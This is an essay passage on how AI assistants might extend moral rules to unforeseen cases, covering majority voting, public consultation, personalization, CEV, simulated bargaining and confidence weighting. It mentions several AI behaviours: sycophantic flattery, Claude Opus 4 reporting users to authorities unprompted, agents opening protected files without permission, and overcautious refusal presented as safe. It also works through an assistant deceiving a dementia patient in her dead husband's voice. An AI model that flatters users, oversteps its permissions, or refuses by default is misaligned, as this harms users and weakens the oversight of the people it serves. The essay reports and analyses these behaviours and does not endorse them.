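Training can then exaggerate a narrow majority. Suppose the assistant can only tell or refuse, and is equally likely to do either before training. With a 55 to 45 split, the scores differ by $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$, and after training the odds are

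$$\frac{P(\text{tell})}{P(\text{refuse})} = e^{0.20\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is how hard training pushes towards high scores. If $\beta$ is 1, the assistant tells the brother 55% of the time. If $\beta$ is 10, it tells him 88% of the time, and if $\beta$ is 20, 98% of the time. This may be one reason why models' answers vary less than people's.

The reward model also has to score cases that nobody compared, using what it learned from the cases people did compare. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can lead a simple reward model to score one response below another even when everyone who compared the two preferred the first, because the formula that best fits the other comparisons gets this one wrong.

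Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It could help them decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. Training combines people's judgments in any case, so the alternative is to do it without examining the method. The theory mostly proves that every voting rule has some defect and doesn't establish which defects matter most, but developers can still use it to reject methods that almost nobody would defend, such as one that lets paraphrases of the same answer decide the result.

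### Asking the public about a developer's rules

Developers have also begun to ask the public about the rules they write for their models. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts on which people were likely to disagree. A language model ranked the same responses by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the answers suggested, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible.

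The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If people split 80 to 20 over which of two responses is better, no single ranking can agree with them more than 80% of the time. So the Model Spec might suit a divided public as well as any one document could, or it might conflict with views that most people share. The language model also had to interpret the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might have ranked the responses differently, so some of the disagreement could be about how to extend the rules rather than about the rules themselves.

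The later *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's reasons as well as their rankings. It released about 15,000 criteria, most written by participants, for judging responses to 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the model to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The full dataset keeps such conflicts, while a shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. The researchers warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

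Scores based on either version predicted about 75% of the crowd's combined ranking, but only slightly over 60% of individual choices between two responses. A person's criteria are better evidence than their verdicts of how they might extend a rule, but each criterion applies to a single prompt. Participants saw up to 20 prompts each, so researchers could learn more by checking whether each person applied similar criteria across them.

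Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which might influence the constitution for its Claude models. People can explain and revise their views in a discussion in a way they can't in a survey, but these participants don't represent the public and have no vote. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew on many more people, interviewed in 159 countries, but the interviews covered their hopes and fears, not how a model should apply a rule.

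These exercises rest on the idea that people who live with a rule should have some say in it. One objection is that the company chooses the participants and the questions and keeps the final decision. OpenAI's survey also required participants to read English. OpenAI replies that it can't simply adopt people's preferences about single prompts, because people may overlook wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a fair reason to reject some proposals, but it means the public only advises the company. The survey also focused on preferences that participants shared, so it offers little guidance when opinion splits 55 to 45.

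### Following the user

A model could extend rules as its user does instead of combining everyone's judgments. A user who asks whether planning a surprise party would break her rule against lying wants help with her own rule, so a poll of strangers is irrelevant. Respect for people's right to run their own lives favours this approach. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason for letting users change much of a model's behaviour. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding a very wide range of moral questions.

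The danger of following the user is flattery. Someone who has already lied will probably like a reading of the rule under which she didn't lie. A model that adjusts to her reactions may learn to give her that reading, and she would mistake her own wishes for advice. The Model Spec addresses part of this problem by making truthfulness and objectivity defaults that a user can change only by explicit instruction. A model could also follow the judgments a user makes when she has nothing at stake. If someone had asked the brother last year whether a hospital should give his medical details to an estranged sister, he might have said no.

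An AI also can't tell which pattern a user follows from a few judgments. Of the 55 people who would tell the brother about the allergy, 30 go by purpose and 25 by consequences, and the two groups disagree about the addiction question. Current personalization methods estimate a user's preferences by comparing a handful of her choices with those of other users, so they could easily confuse the two groups. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalization may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

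A harder problem is that most moral rules protect someone other than the person applying them. In the hospital case, the user is the brother, and the confidentiality rule protects his sister. If the assistant extended the rule as he does, it would protect her only from people who already agreed that they shouldn't have her information. Defenders of matching the user can reply that the assistant should do so only for choices that mainly affect the user, and follow fixed limits for the rest. The Model Spec similarly has hard rules against contributing to catastrophes, physical harm and crime, which users can't change. But such rules don't cover the many broken promises, small deceptions and betrayed secrets that hurt other people but aren't serious enough for a hard rule.

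An AI could also follow the person whom the rule protects. Patients can waive their own confidentiality, so the hospital could ask them on admission which relatives it may talk to. This works when the rule protects one identifiable person who can answer in advance, but not for a rule against polluting a river.

### Following the local culture

For rules that people share, local custom may be a better guide than any one person's view. A patient who confides in her doctor relies on what people around her take confidentiality to mean. If families there normally share medical news, she may expect the doctor to tell her brother about an allergy, but elsewhere she might feel betrayed if the doctor told him.

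Matching the local majority can also leave fewer people dissatisfied. Suppose 70% of people in one region would forbid telling the brother, and 70% in another region of equal size would allow it. A single policy for both regions would go against the judgment of half the population, compared with 30% if the AI followed each region's majority.

However, that 30% may include the people who most need the rule. A woman who left home to escape her family's control may well have an estranged brother, and local custom might give him a right to know everything about her. Culture is also a rough guide to individuals. In Barrett and colleagues' study, the harshness of people's judgments varied far more within societies than between them. A defender of local matching could treat custom as a default that individuals can override. That would protect a patient who had left instructions, but not one who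 was afraid to leave them or didn't know she could.

Some cases involve more than one local culture. The patient might live in one country and have her accident in another, while her brother phones from a third. Courts have rules for deciding whose law applies, and AI developers would need similar rules for customs. There is a strong case for following the customs where the hospital is, since her doctors promised confidentiality there, but she may have understood the promise according to the customs of her own country. Language is a poor guide to which culture applies, because Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries.

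### Reproducing the spread of answers

Following the majority, the user or the local culture usually produces one answer for each case. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could preserve disagreement instead. An Overton pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable answers. A steerable model adopts a particular outlook on request. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a given population do.

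The Overton approach suits a student who asks whether the hospital should tell the brother, since the model can explain all three views. But the hospital's assistant has to either disclose the allergy or withhold it. If the assistant were steerable, someone would have to decide who may steer it. A distributional assistant would disclose the allergy to 55% of the brothers who called with the same question.

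Distributional answers have an advantage when one model talks to millions of people. In this case, they match the view of people who go by the wording 45% of the time, whereas answers based on majority rule never do. Reproducing the spread of views also keeps minority views in circulation, which Halpern and colleagues consider particularly valuable in creative work.

The main objection is that like cases then get unlike treatment. Two brothers with identical questions would get different answers with probability $2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45$, or about 50%, and the hospital could give the unlucky one no reason. None of the 100 people thinks that the assistant should leave this to chance. A brother could also simply call again. With a fresh draw each time, the chance that he learns about the allergy within $k$ calls is

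$$1 - 0.45^k,$$

which is 91% after three calls. Since the assistant can't take back a disclosure, in practice random answers would favour the people who want to disclose.

The hospital could prevent this by drawing once for each case and keeping to the result. Hospitals write rules partly to reduce the chance that an answer depends on which nurse picks up the phone, although defenders might point out that human institutions still produce a spread of answers. A lottery is easier to defend when people have equal claims to something they can't share, as in Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study, where people often chose to flip a coin. In the brother's case, people disagree about whether he has any claim at all.

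Randomness may also be a way to break a deadlock. Suppose the three groups rank the assistant's options differently from before:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | refuse | pass it on | tell |
| 30 | pass it on | tell | refuse |
| 25 | tell | refuse | pass it on |

Now 70 people prefer refusing to passing the question on, 75 prefer passing it on to telling, and 55 prefer telling to refusing. Whatever the assistant does, a majority would prefer something else. Halpern and colleagues discuss one solution, a maximal lottery, which is a set of probabilities that no alternative beats on average. Here the assistant would refuse with probability 0.5, tell the brother with probability 0.4 and pass the question on with probability 0.1. These probabilities don't match the share of people who like each option best, so a lottery can settle a disagreement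 fairly without reproducing it. When a majority prefers one option to every other, the maximal lottery always chooses that option.

### What people judge and what is right

A more general objection to all of these proposals is that majority opinion doesn't determine what is right. A model that had matched American attitudes towards gay people a few decades ago would have repeated a view that many Americans later rejected, and might have slowed the change by repeating it so often.

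Noothigattu and colleagues defend voting on the grounds that there is no agreed specification of ethical truth. But people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. If moral questions have no right answers, it isn't obvious why a majority's opinion should carry special authority.

A majority can be good evidence of what is right because voting cancels out scattered mistakes, but voting also amplifies shared ones. Suppose 1,001 people judge a case independently. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right less than 0.1% of the time. People who grew up with the same prejudice make the same mistakes, so asking a wider range of people helps only if the added people don't make those mistakes too.

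A second reply is that an AI should match people's views because doing so is fair, whether or not those views are right. A company that puts one assistant in thousands of hospitals exercises power over patients, who can reasonably ask it to rely on more than its own opinion of what is right. This is a good reason to give people a say, but it supports voting and public consultation more than copying people's opinions. A system that infers those opinions from old data doesn't give people the chance to hear objections or change their minds.

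Developers already consider themselves free to overrule public judgment. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score on their criteria isn't always better, because what the crowd wants can conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom. Anyone who overrules people's judgments needs another standard for deciding when those judgments are mistaken. One candidate is what people would think if they were better informed or had reflected longer, but a model that followed it would no longer match people's actual judgments.

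## Should an AI follow reflection, agreement or a fixed way of reading rules?

A woman with dementia asks every evening where her husband is. Whenever someone tells her that he died six years ago, she grieves as if hearing it for the first time. Her daughter asks an AI assistant to phone her mother in his voice and say that he will be home later. The assistant has a rule against deceiving people, but its developers never thought of a case like this. A poll could show what people think of the request now, but most respondents would not have thought about it before.

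Other proposals don't rely on people's present verdicts. The assistant could do what people would want after more thought, or what the people affected would agree to. It could apply a published method for reading its rules. Or it could accept that it doesn't know how to extend the rule, and act cautiously.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a future AI much more intelligent than people. The proposal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that hands him box A does what he asked without giving him what he wanted, which Yudkowsky calls his volition. The AI would try to predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished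 we were", and would act where those wishes agreed.

When people misunderstand their own motives, it matters what they would want if they were more like the person they wish to be. For example, Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him, so the AI would not treat the killing as something he wants.

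Yudkowsky names three things that can make such predictions a poor guide. Spread is how unpredictable a person's wishes are, muddle is how far they contradict one another, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. The daughter's wishes would have spread if nobody could predict whether she would regret the phone calls. They would be muddled if she would feel like a liar if the calls happened but cruel if they didn't.

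The AI would consider how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should stop them from destroying the cheesecake that exists. When people's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

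Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account from an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that the AI should leave people alone wherever their wishes don't agree. It would protect them from extinction but let them choose their own pizza toppings. This works for pizza because people can have different toppings, but the assistant can't leave the daughter's question alone in the same way, because it either phones her mother or doesn't.

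The full proposal was not meant for today's assistants, and Arbital describes it as too difficult for a first attempt at building a very advanced AI. Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit for people who want to help a friend: they should go no further than the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligent AI would need different precautions, but the human limit seems sensible for any system whose predictions about people are still unreliable.

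### Whether reflection brings people together

The proposal is most useful if people who disagree now would agree after reflection, and there is a good case that many would. People often disagree because they have different information, have not thought for long or have motives they would disown. Reflection can remove these causes without changing anyone's basic values. Some of the people who disagreed about whether Hank could damage his neighbour's house probably just made different assumptions about the neighbour. People in 42 countries ranked the trolley cases in the same order, which suggests that their values are not wildly different.

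Even a few seconds of thought may reduce disagreement. In Flanagan and colleagues' experiment on time pressure, two participants who had to hurry had a 50% chance of disagreeing about an act that broke only a rule's wording, compared with 44% after a fifteen-second delay. For acts that defeated only the rule's purpose, the chance fell from 49% to 38%. However, the participants were much alike, and fifteen seconds allows little reflection.

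Arbital adds that people can agree on a method before they agree on an answer. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both accept that an AI should work it out from the evidence. But the physicists are trying to find the same quantity, whereas moral questions may not have a single answer that everyone is trying to find.

Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, explains why agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence of agreement on strange ones. The essay compares moral views to the San Francisco area's rail lines, several of which share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but with unlimited power, the utilitarians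 might fill the universe with drugged, blissful rats and the believers might fill it with hymns of praise.

A simple model shows how quickly agreement can disappear. One person judges acts by how honest they are, and another by how much good they do. Each gives acts a score, with zero as the line between acceptable and unacceptable. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve centred on zero and have a correlation of $r$, then

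$$P(\text{opposite verdicts}) = \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}.$$

In everyday life, lies usually do harm, so $r$ might be 0.9, and the two people disagree in about 14% of cases. They disagree in half of cases if $r$ falls to 0, and in two thirds if it falls to −0.5. A machine that can imitate a dead man's voice makes kind deceptions much easier, which lowers $r$. The two people then disagree more often even though neither has changed her values. More knowledge won't settle their disagreements, because they already agree on the facts.

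The same conflict can arise within one person. Alexander expects to find the conclusions of either line of moral reasoning repugnant, because his own morality is to follow both at once.

The online post *CEV* concludes that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes". A reply proposes that an AI should combine people's wishes first and extrapolate them afterwards. But that would require some kind of vote on present opinions, and the reflection would then start from a compromise that perhaps nobody holds. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes how much people's concerns depend on their way of life, contrasting a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who puzzles over a mathematical game. An AI can let people pursue different interests, so these differences are less of a problem than cases where people want incompatible things from the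 same decision.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suggests there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to a question such as whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care that an AI does it their way, even if they can't say what their way is. Two people with the same values might also refine them differently, so Carlsmith asks "whose version of philosophy?" an AI should follow.

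Someone also has to decide what counts as good reflection. A person's conclusions may depend on which arguments she hears first, or on which of her conflicting wishes she trusts. Her later approval can't show that a method was good, because successful indoctrination would also leave her approving of it. In the experiments on learning from outcomes, people who saw different results came to favour different ways of deciding, which is some evidence that the path to a conclusion affects it. A defender of reflection can reply that a fully informed person would know about both sets of outcomes. That would remove the difference in evidence, but the order in which she learned it might still affect her conclusions.

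These doubts matter less for prohibitions. Almost any course of careful reflection would still lead a person to condemn torture for fun, whatever she concluded about the phone calls. So reflection seems more useful for ruling things out than for settling close cases. This also supports Yudkowsky's view that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to promote it.

Researchers could test for convergence by giving people in several countries the same facts and arguments about new cases, in different orders, and asking for their verdicts again months later. The proposal would gain support if opposing groups moved closer together regardless of the order, and lose it if the order determined their final verdicts or if verdicts in different countries moved further apart.

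### A rule, a simulated bargain or a real one

People with different values can still reach an agreement that leaves each of them better off. Levine and colleagues think people approximate such agreements in a resource-rational way, and they want AI systems to do the same. An AI can simulate the negotiation or reuse an earlier result, and it can save effort by settling many cases at once.

| What the agreement settles | Real people negotiate | The AI simulates them | The AI reuses a result |
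|---|---|---|---|
| One case | A citizens' assembly on a single issue | Virtual bargaining | A precedent |
| How much weight each person's welfare gets | A public health body that sets priorities | Estimating what weight each person would think a decision gives her | Stored weights |
| A rule for many cases | A legislature | Universalization | An ordinary rule |

The system should choose the method with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the effort it takes. Suppose, using invented numbers on a single scale, that following a rule takes 1 unit of effort, simulating a bargain takes 5 and bringing real people together takes 40. In a routine case, the expected benefits are 99, 99 and 100 respectively, so the system should follow the rule. In an unusual case, they are 60, 75 and 100, so it should simulate a bargain. In a grave case, they are 600, 750 and 1,000, so it should bring real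 people together.

| Method | Routine case | Unusual case | Unusual case with ten times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | **98** | 59 | 599 |
| Simulate a bargain | 94 | **70** | 745 |
| Hold real talks | 60 | 60 | **960** |

Levine and colleagues tested part of this on four models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. In one story, an AI agent has to decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file without permission when nobody can reach the collaborator. In 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone and do little harm. In 120 easy cases, it would help only the rule-breaker and do more harm. One prompt told the models to follow rules, another to simulate a negotiation, and a third to choose between the two. Under the third prompt, they were to simulate a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and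 to follow a rule otherwise.

Rule-following used little computation and worked well in the easy cases but badly in the hard ones. Simulated bargaining was almost always correct but produced the most text, a rough measure of computation. Models that could choose their method came in between, and having the choice helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

A high score shows that a model can apply the researchers' standard, but not that real people would have agreed. The researchers set the correct answers themselves, according to what would benefit everyone, so the right answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. In the bargaining prompt, they also told the models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore other ideas about rights and virtue. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to help write the stories, which may have made them easier for that model.

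The prompt also told models to assume that their answer wouldn't set a precedent. A widely used assistant can't assume this. If it opened protected files whenever it thought the owner would agree, people would stop relying on the protection. The assistant could notice this problem through universalization, which means considering what would happen if every assistant felt free to do the same.

A more basic objection is that simulated people want whatever the modeller thinks they want. In the phone case, suppose the daughter gains 4 and her mother gains $6 - d$, where $d$ is how bad it is for the mother to be deceived. Multiplying their gains gives the mutual benefit,

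$$4(6-d).$$

If $d$ is 1, the benefit is 20, and the simulated pair agree to the calls. If $d$ is 7, the calls leave the mother worse off, so she would refuse. Choosing $d$ already assumes an answer to the question the assistant had to settle, which is whether deception is bad for someone who never finds out, and the simulation can only repeat that answer. A language model may also make its simulated parties too similar, since models' answers vary less than people's.

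The best reply is that every method contains assumptions, and a simulation at least makes them visible. A rule against deceiving people also depends on an assumption about $d$, but leaves it unstated. Levine and colleagues' method allows for consulting real people when a simulation is unreliable, and they suggest that AI systems could argue on behalf of different parties while a human committee accepts or rejects the result. In another of their examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every neighbour has agreed to a New Year's Eve party. An AI that knew about the agreement could allow an exception, while a police officer who didn't know about it would reasonably refuse one.

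This reply works for the party because the neighbours can say whether the AI has understood them. It works less well for the mother, who may be unable to say what she wants. The AI must also recognise when its simulation of someone is unreliable, but it may be confident in a mistaken one.

Even perfect knowledge of what people want doesn't determine a bargain, because the result depends on what happens if talks fail. Arbital discusses a version of extrapolated volition in which representatives of different people negotiate, and a randomly chosen one becomes dictator if they can't agree. If 1% of people sincerely wanted to make everyone else's life hell, and hell were 100 times as bad as a good future is good, everyone else could expect a failed negotiation to be worth

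$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

They would be better off accepting a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% could demand everything. Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that this is reason enough to reject the random dictator as a starting point. Starting from people's present rights and property would avoid this problem but preserve whatever is unfair about them.

Researchers could test simulated bargaining by having a system predict an agreement and then comparing the prediction with what the real parties negotiate. Accurate predictions for people from many backgrounds would be evidence that the method works, but errors that usually favoured the system's user, or people like its developers, would be strong evidence against it.

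### A published method for reading rules

A developer can avoid guessing at anyone's wishes by publishing how its AI must read its rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes several methods courts use, besides choosing between wording and purpose, that could serve as models. Higher laws override lower ones, and earlier decisions bind later courts. A court can refuse to apply a provision when the result would be so absurd that no reasonable person could endorse it, or strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone.

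The paper argues that constitutional AI lacks most of this structure. In the original method, a model criticises an answer using a principle drawn at random from the list, without first checking that the principle applies. There is also no record of the drafters' discussions to explain what they meant. Principles can conflict, as when one calls for the answer that is least risky for humanity in the long run and another calls for respecting people's independence. Anthropic's researchers said that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for seriously immoral conduct, although the company had not explicitly told it to. The paper suggests that a broad principle about humanity could produce such behaviour, but acknowledges that the causal link is hard to establish.

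OpenAI's Model Spec settles some conflicts in advance by separating hard rules from defaults that users can change. A full method would also need to specify how to read each rule. On a narrow reading, the rule against deception forbids the phone call because the mother would believe something false. On a broad reading, the rule exists to stop people from being harmed by deception, so it may allow the call. The absurdity test wouldn't help, since many reasonable people would endorse a refusal.

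The main advantage of a published method is predictability. The daughter could find out what the assistant would do before relying on it, and outsiders could check whether it followed its own method. A strict reading also protects people from false excuses. A fraudster could tell the assistant the same story as the daughter in order to ask an old woman for her bank details in her husband's voice.

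A literal reading will sometimes cause harm that nobody intended. How much this matters depends on how often unforeseen cases arise and how well the AI understands the purposes of the rules. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are unforeseen. An AI that reads the rules literally gets half of these wrong and all the others right, so it makes 50 mistakes. An AI that reads them according to their purpose gets only 10 of the unforeseen cases wrong, but it also misjudges 1% of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so it makes 109 mistakes. The purposive reading still does less harm if a mistake in an unforeseen case is more than $99/40$, or about 2.5, times as bad as one in an ordinary case.

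A method doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts either. In the tests with five judge models, naming a method often reduced disagreement, but the size of the reduction depended on the principle. Contrary to the paper's reasoning, allowing fewer methods can increase disagreement. If 11 of 12 methods lead to the same verdict, the entropy is 0.41. If a developer keeps only two methods, including the one that leads to a different verdict, the entropy rises to 1. A developer therefore has to choose methods that lead to the same verdicts or specify which method takes priority.

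That choice also favours some people's ways of extending rules over others', since the weight people give to wording varies between countries. A developer can defend it by arguing that people can plan around a rule they would not have chosen, as drivers do when they visit a country with different traffic laws.

The case for a fixed way of reading rules depends on people being able to predict what the AI will do. Researchers could test this by giving people the rules, with or without the published method, and asking them to predict the AI's verdicts on new cases. If the method made little difference to their accuracy, it would lack its main advantage. It would also be a poor choice if records of real use showed that the harm from literal readings fell mostly on people with no other source of help.

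### Lowering confidence in a rule

An AI could divide its confidence among several moral views instead of choosing one. Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose in *Accounting for Context* that this division should change with the situation. A rule against vehicles in the park should get less weight when an ambulance arrives, because the rule's makers didn't have ambulances in mind. Predictions of consequences should count for less when the AI has little time or information.

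In one version of their method, the system multiplies its initial confidence in each view, $c_t$, by a factor $g_t$ for how well that view suits the situation, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$c'_t = \frac{g_t c_t}{\sum_s g_s c_s}.$$

It then averages the views' scores for each option, weighted by its adjusted confidence in each view, and picks the option with the highest average. Say the assistant starts with a confidence of 0.7 in the rule against deception and 0.3 in judging by consequences. The phone call scores −2 under the rule and 3 by consequences, and declining scores 0 under both. The average for the call is $0.7(-2) + 0.3(3) = -0.5$, so the assistant declines. If the case is so unusual that the rule's factor is 0.2, confidence in the rule falls to 0.32. The average for the call rises to about 1.4, and the assistant phones.

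However, the consequences of an unusual act are also hard to predict. Nobody knows whether the mother will be calmer after a month of calls or start waiting by the door. If the assistant multiplies its confidence in consequences by 0.2 as well, the two factors cancel out, its confidence returns to 0.7 and 0.3, and it declines again. So novelty alone is not a reason to abandon a rule. The system has to estimate whether the rule or the prediction has lost more reliability.

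The method can also choose an option that scores lower than an alternative under every view being considered, as Szabo and Modgil prove. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of scarce insulin. Under one view, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0. Under the other, the insulin scores 4 and the patient 3, so the insulin scores higher under both. But the method can weight the views differently for each option. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the insulin averages 2.2. With weights of 0.13 and 0.87, the patient averages 2.61, so the robot saves the patient.

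Szabo and Modgil compare this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Women applying to the University of California, Berkeley, had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower one overall, because more of them applied to the most selective departments. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the result shows the limits of methods that ignore context. But the patient gets the higher average largely because the second view scores every option higher and has more weight when the system judges that option. A developer could prevent this by using the same weights for every option in a case, so that if every view scored the insulin higher, the average would too.

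Adjusting confidence is worthwhile if it makes the system's doubts more accurate. Researchers could test this by recording how confident a system was in its decisions on a range of new cases, then having informed people review those decisions. If reviewers overturned confident decisions as often as doubtful ones, the adjustments would be adding false precision.

### Asking, declining and choosing what can be undone

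Carlsmith thinks that asking people will often work when an AI is unsure, but describes three situations in which it won't. The case may be too complicated for people to understand, there may be no time to ask, or the AI's wording may determine the answer. For example, the daughter might say no to "Shall I lie to your mother?" and yes to "Shall I comfort your mother?", and an AI that can predict both answers can't ask her without influencing her.

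Declining can also cause harm. In the burning hospital, a robot that waits too long loses both the patient and the insulin. The stakes are lower in the phone case, but declining means that the mother will probably grieve again that evening. The calculation above left this out by scoring declining at 0. If the consequences of another evening of grief score −2, declining averages $0.3(-2) = -0.6$, slightly worse than the call's −0.5. The assistant should then phone, even if it is as confident in the rule as before.

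People also disagree about whether failing to help is as bad as doing harm. Someone whose rule against causing distress covers only actions might see nothing wrong with a refusal, while the Maya villagers who judged silence as harshly as a fatal call might consider it a betrayal. A developer who treats refusal as the safe default has therefore chosen one way of extending rules, perhaps without noticing. Several language models already favoured inaction more than people did, and an instruction to do nothing when in doubt could make that bias worse.

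The strongest argument for declining is that someone else can often help instead. If the assistant refuses to phone, the daughter can ask a relative or a nurse, but nobody can take back a disclosure like the one in the hospital confidentiality case. This argument fails when nobody else can act in time, and it weakens as people come to rely on AI for help they once got from one another.

It is often better to look for a step that can be undone. The assistant could play the mother a real recording of her husband, which might comfort her without telling her anything false, and the family could stop if it upset her. Carlsmith's view that most philosophical mistakes are survivable supports this approach. People often get questions about honesty wrong and recover. It is most important to avoid mistakes that nobody can later correct, such as an early decision about how to govern advanced AI that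 becomes permanent.

But a step may be harder to undo than it looks. After a week of calls, the mother might depend on them, and stopping could be crueller than never having started. In the burning hospital, no option can be undone. Follow-up records would show how well caution works: how often people found help after a refusal, how often someone answered the system's questions in time, and how often a supposedly reversible step was actually reversed. If most refusals left people without help, refusing would be a poor default, even if it looked safe to the developer.
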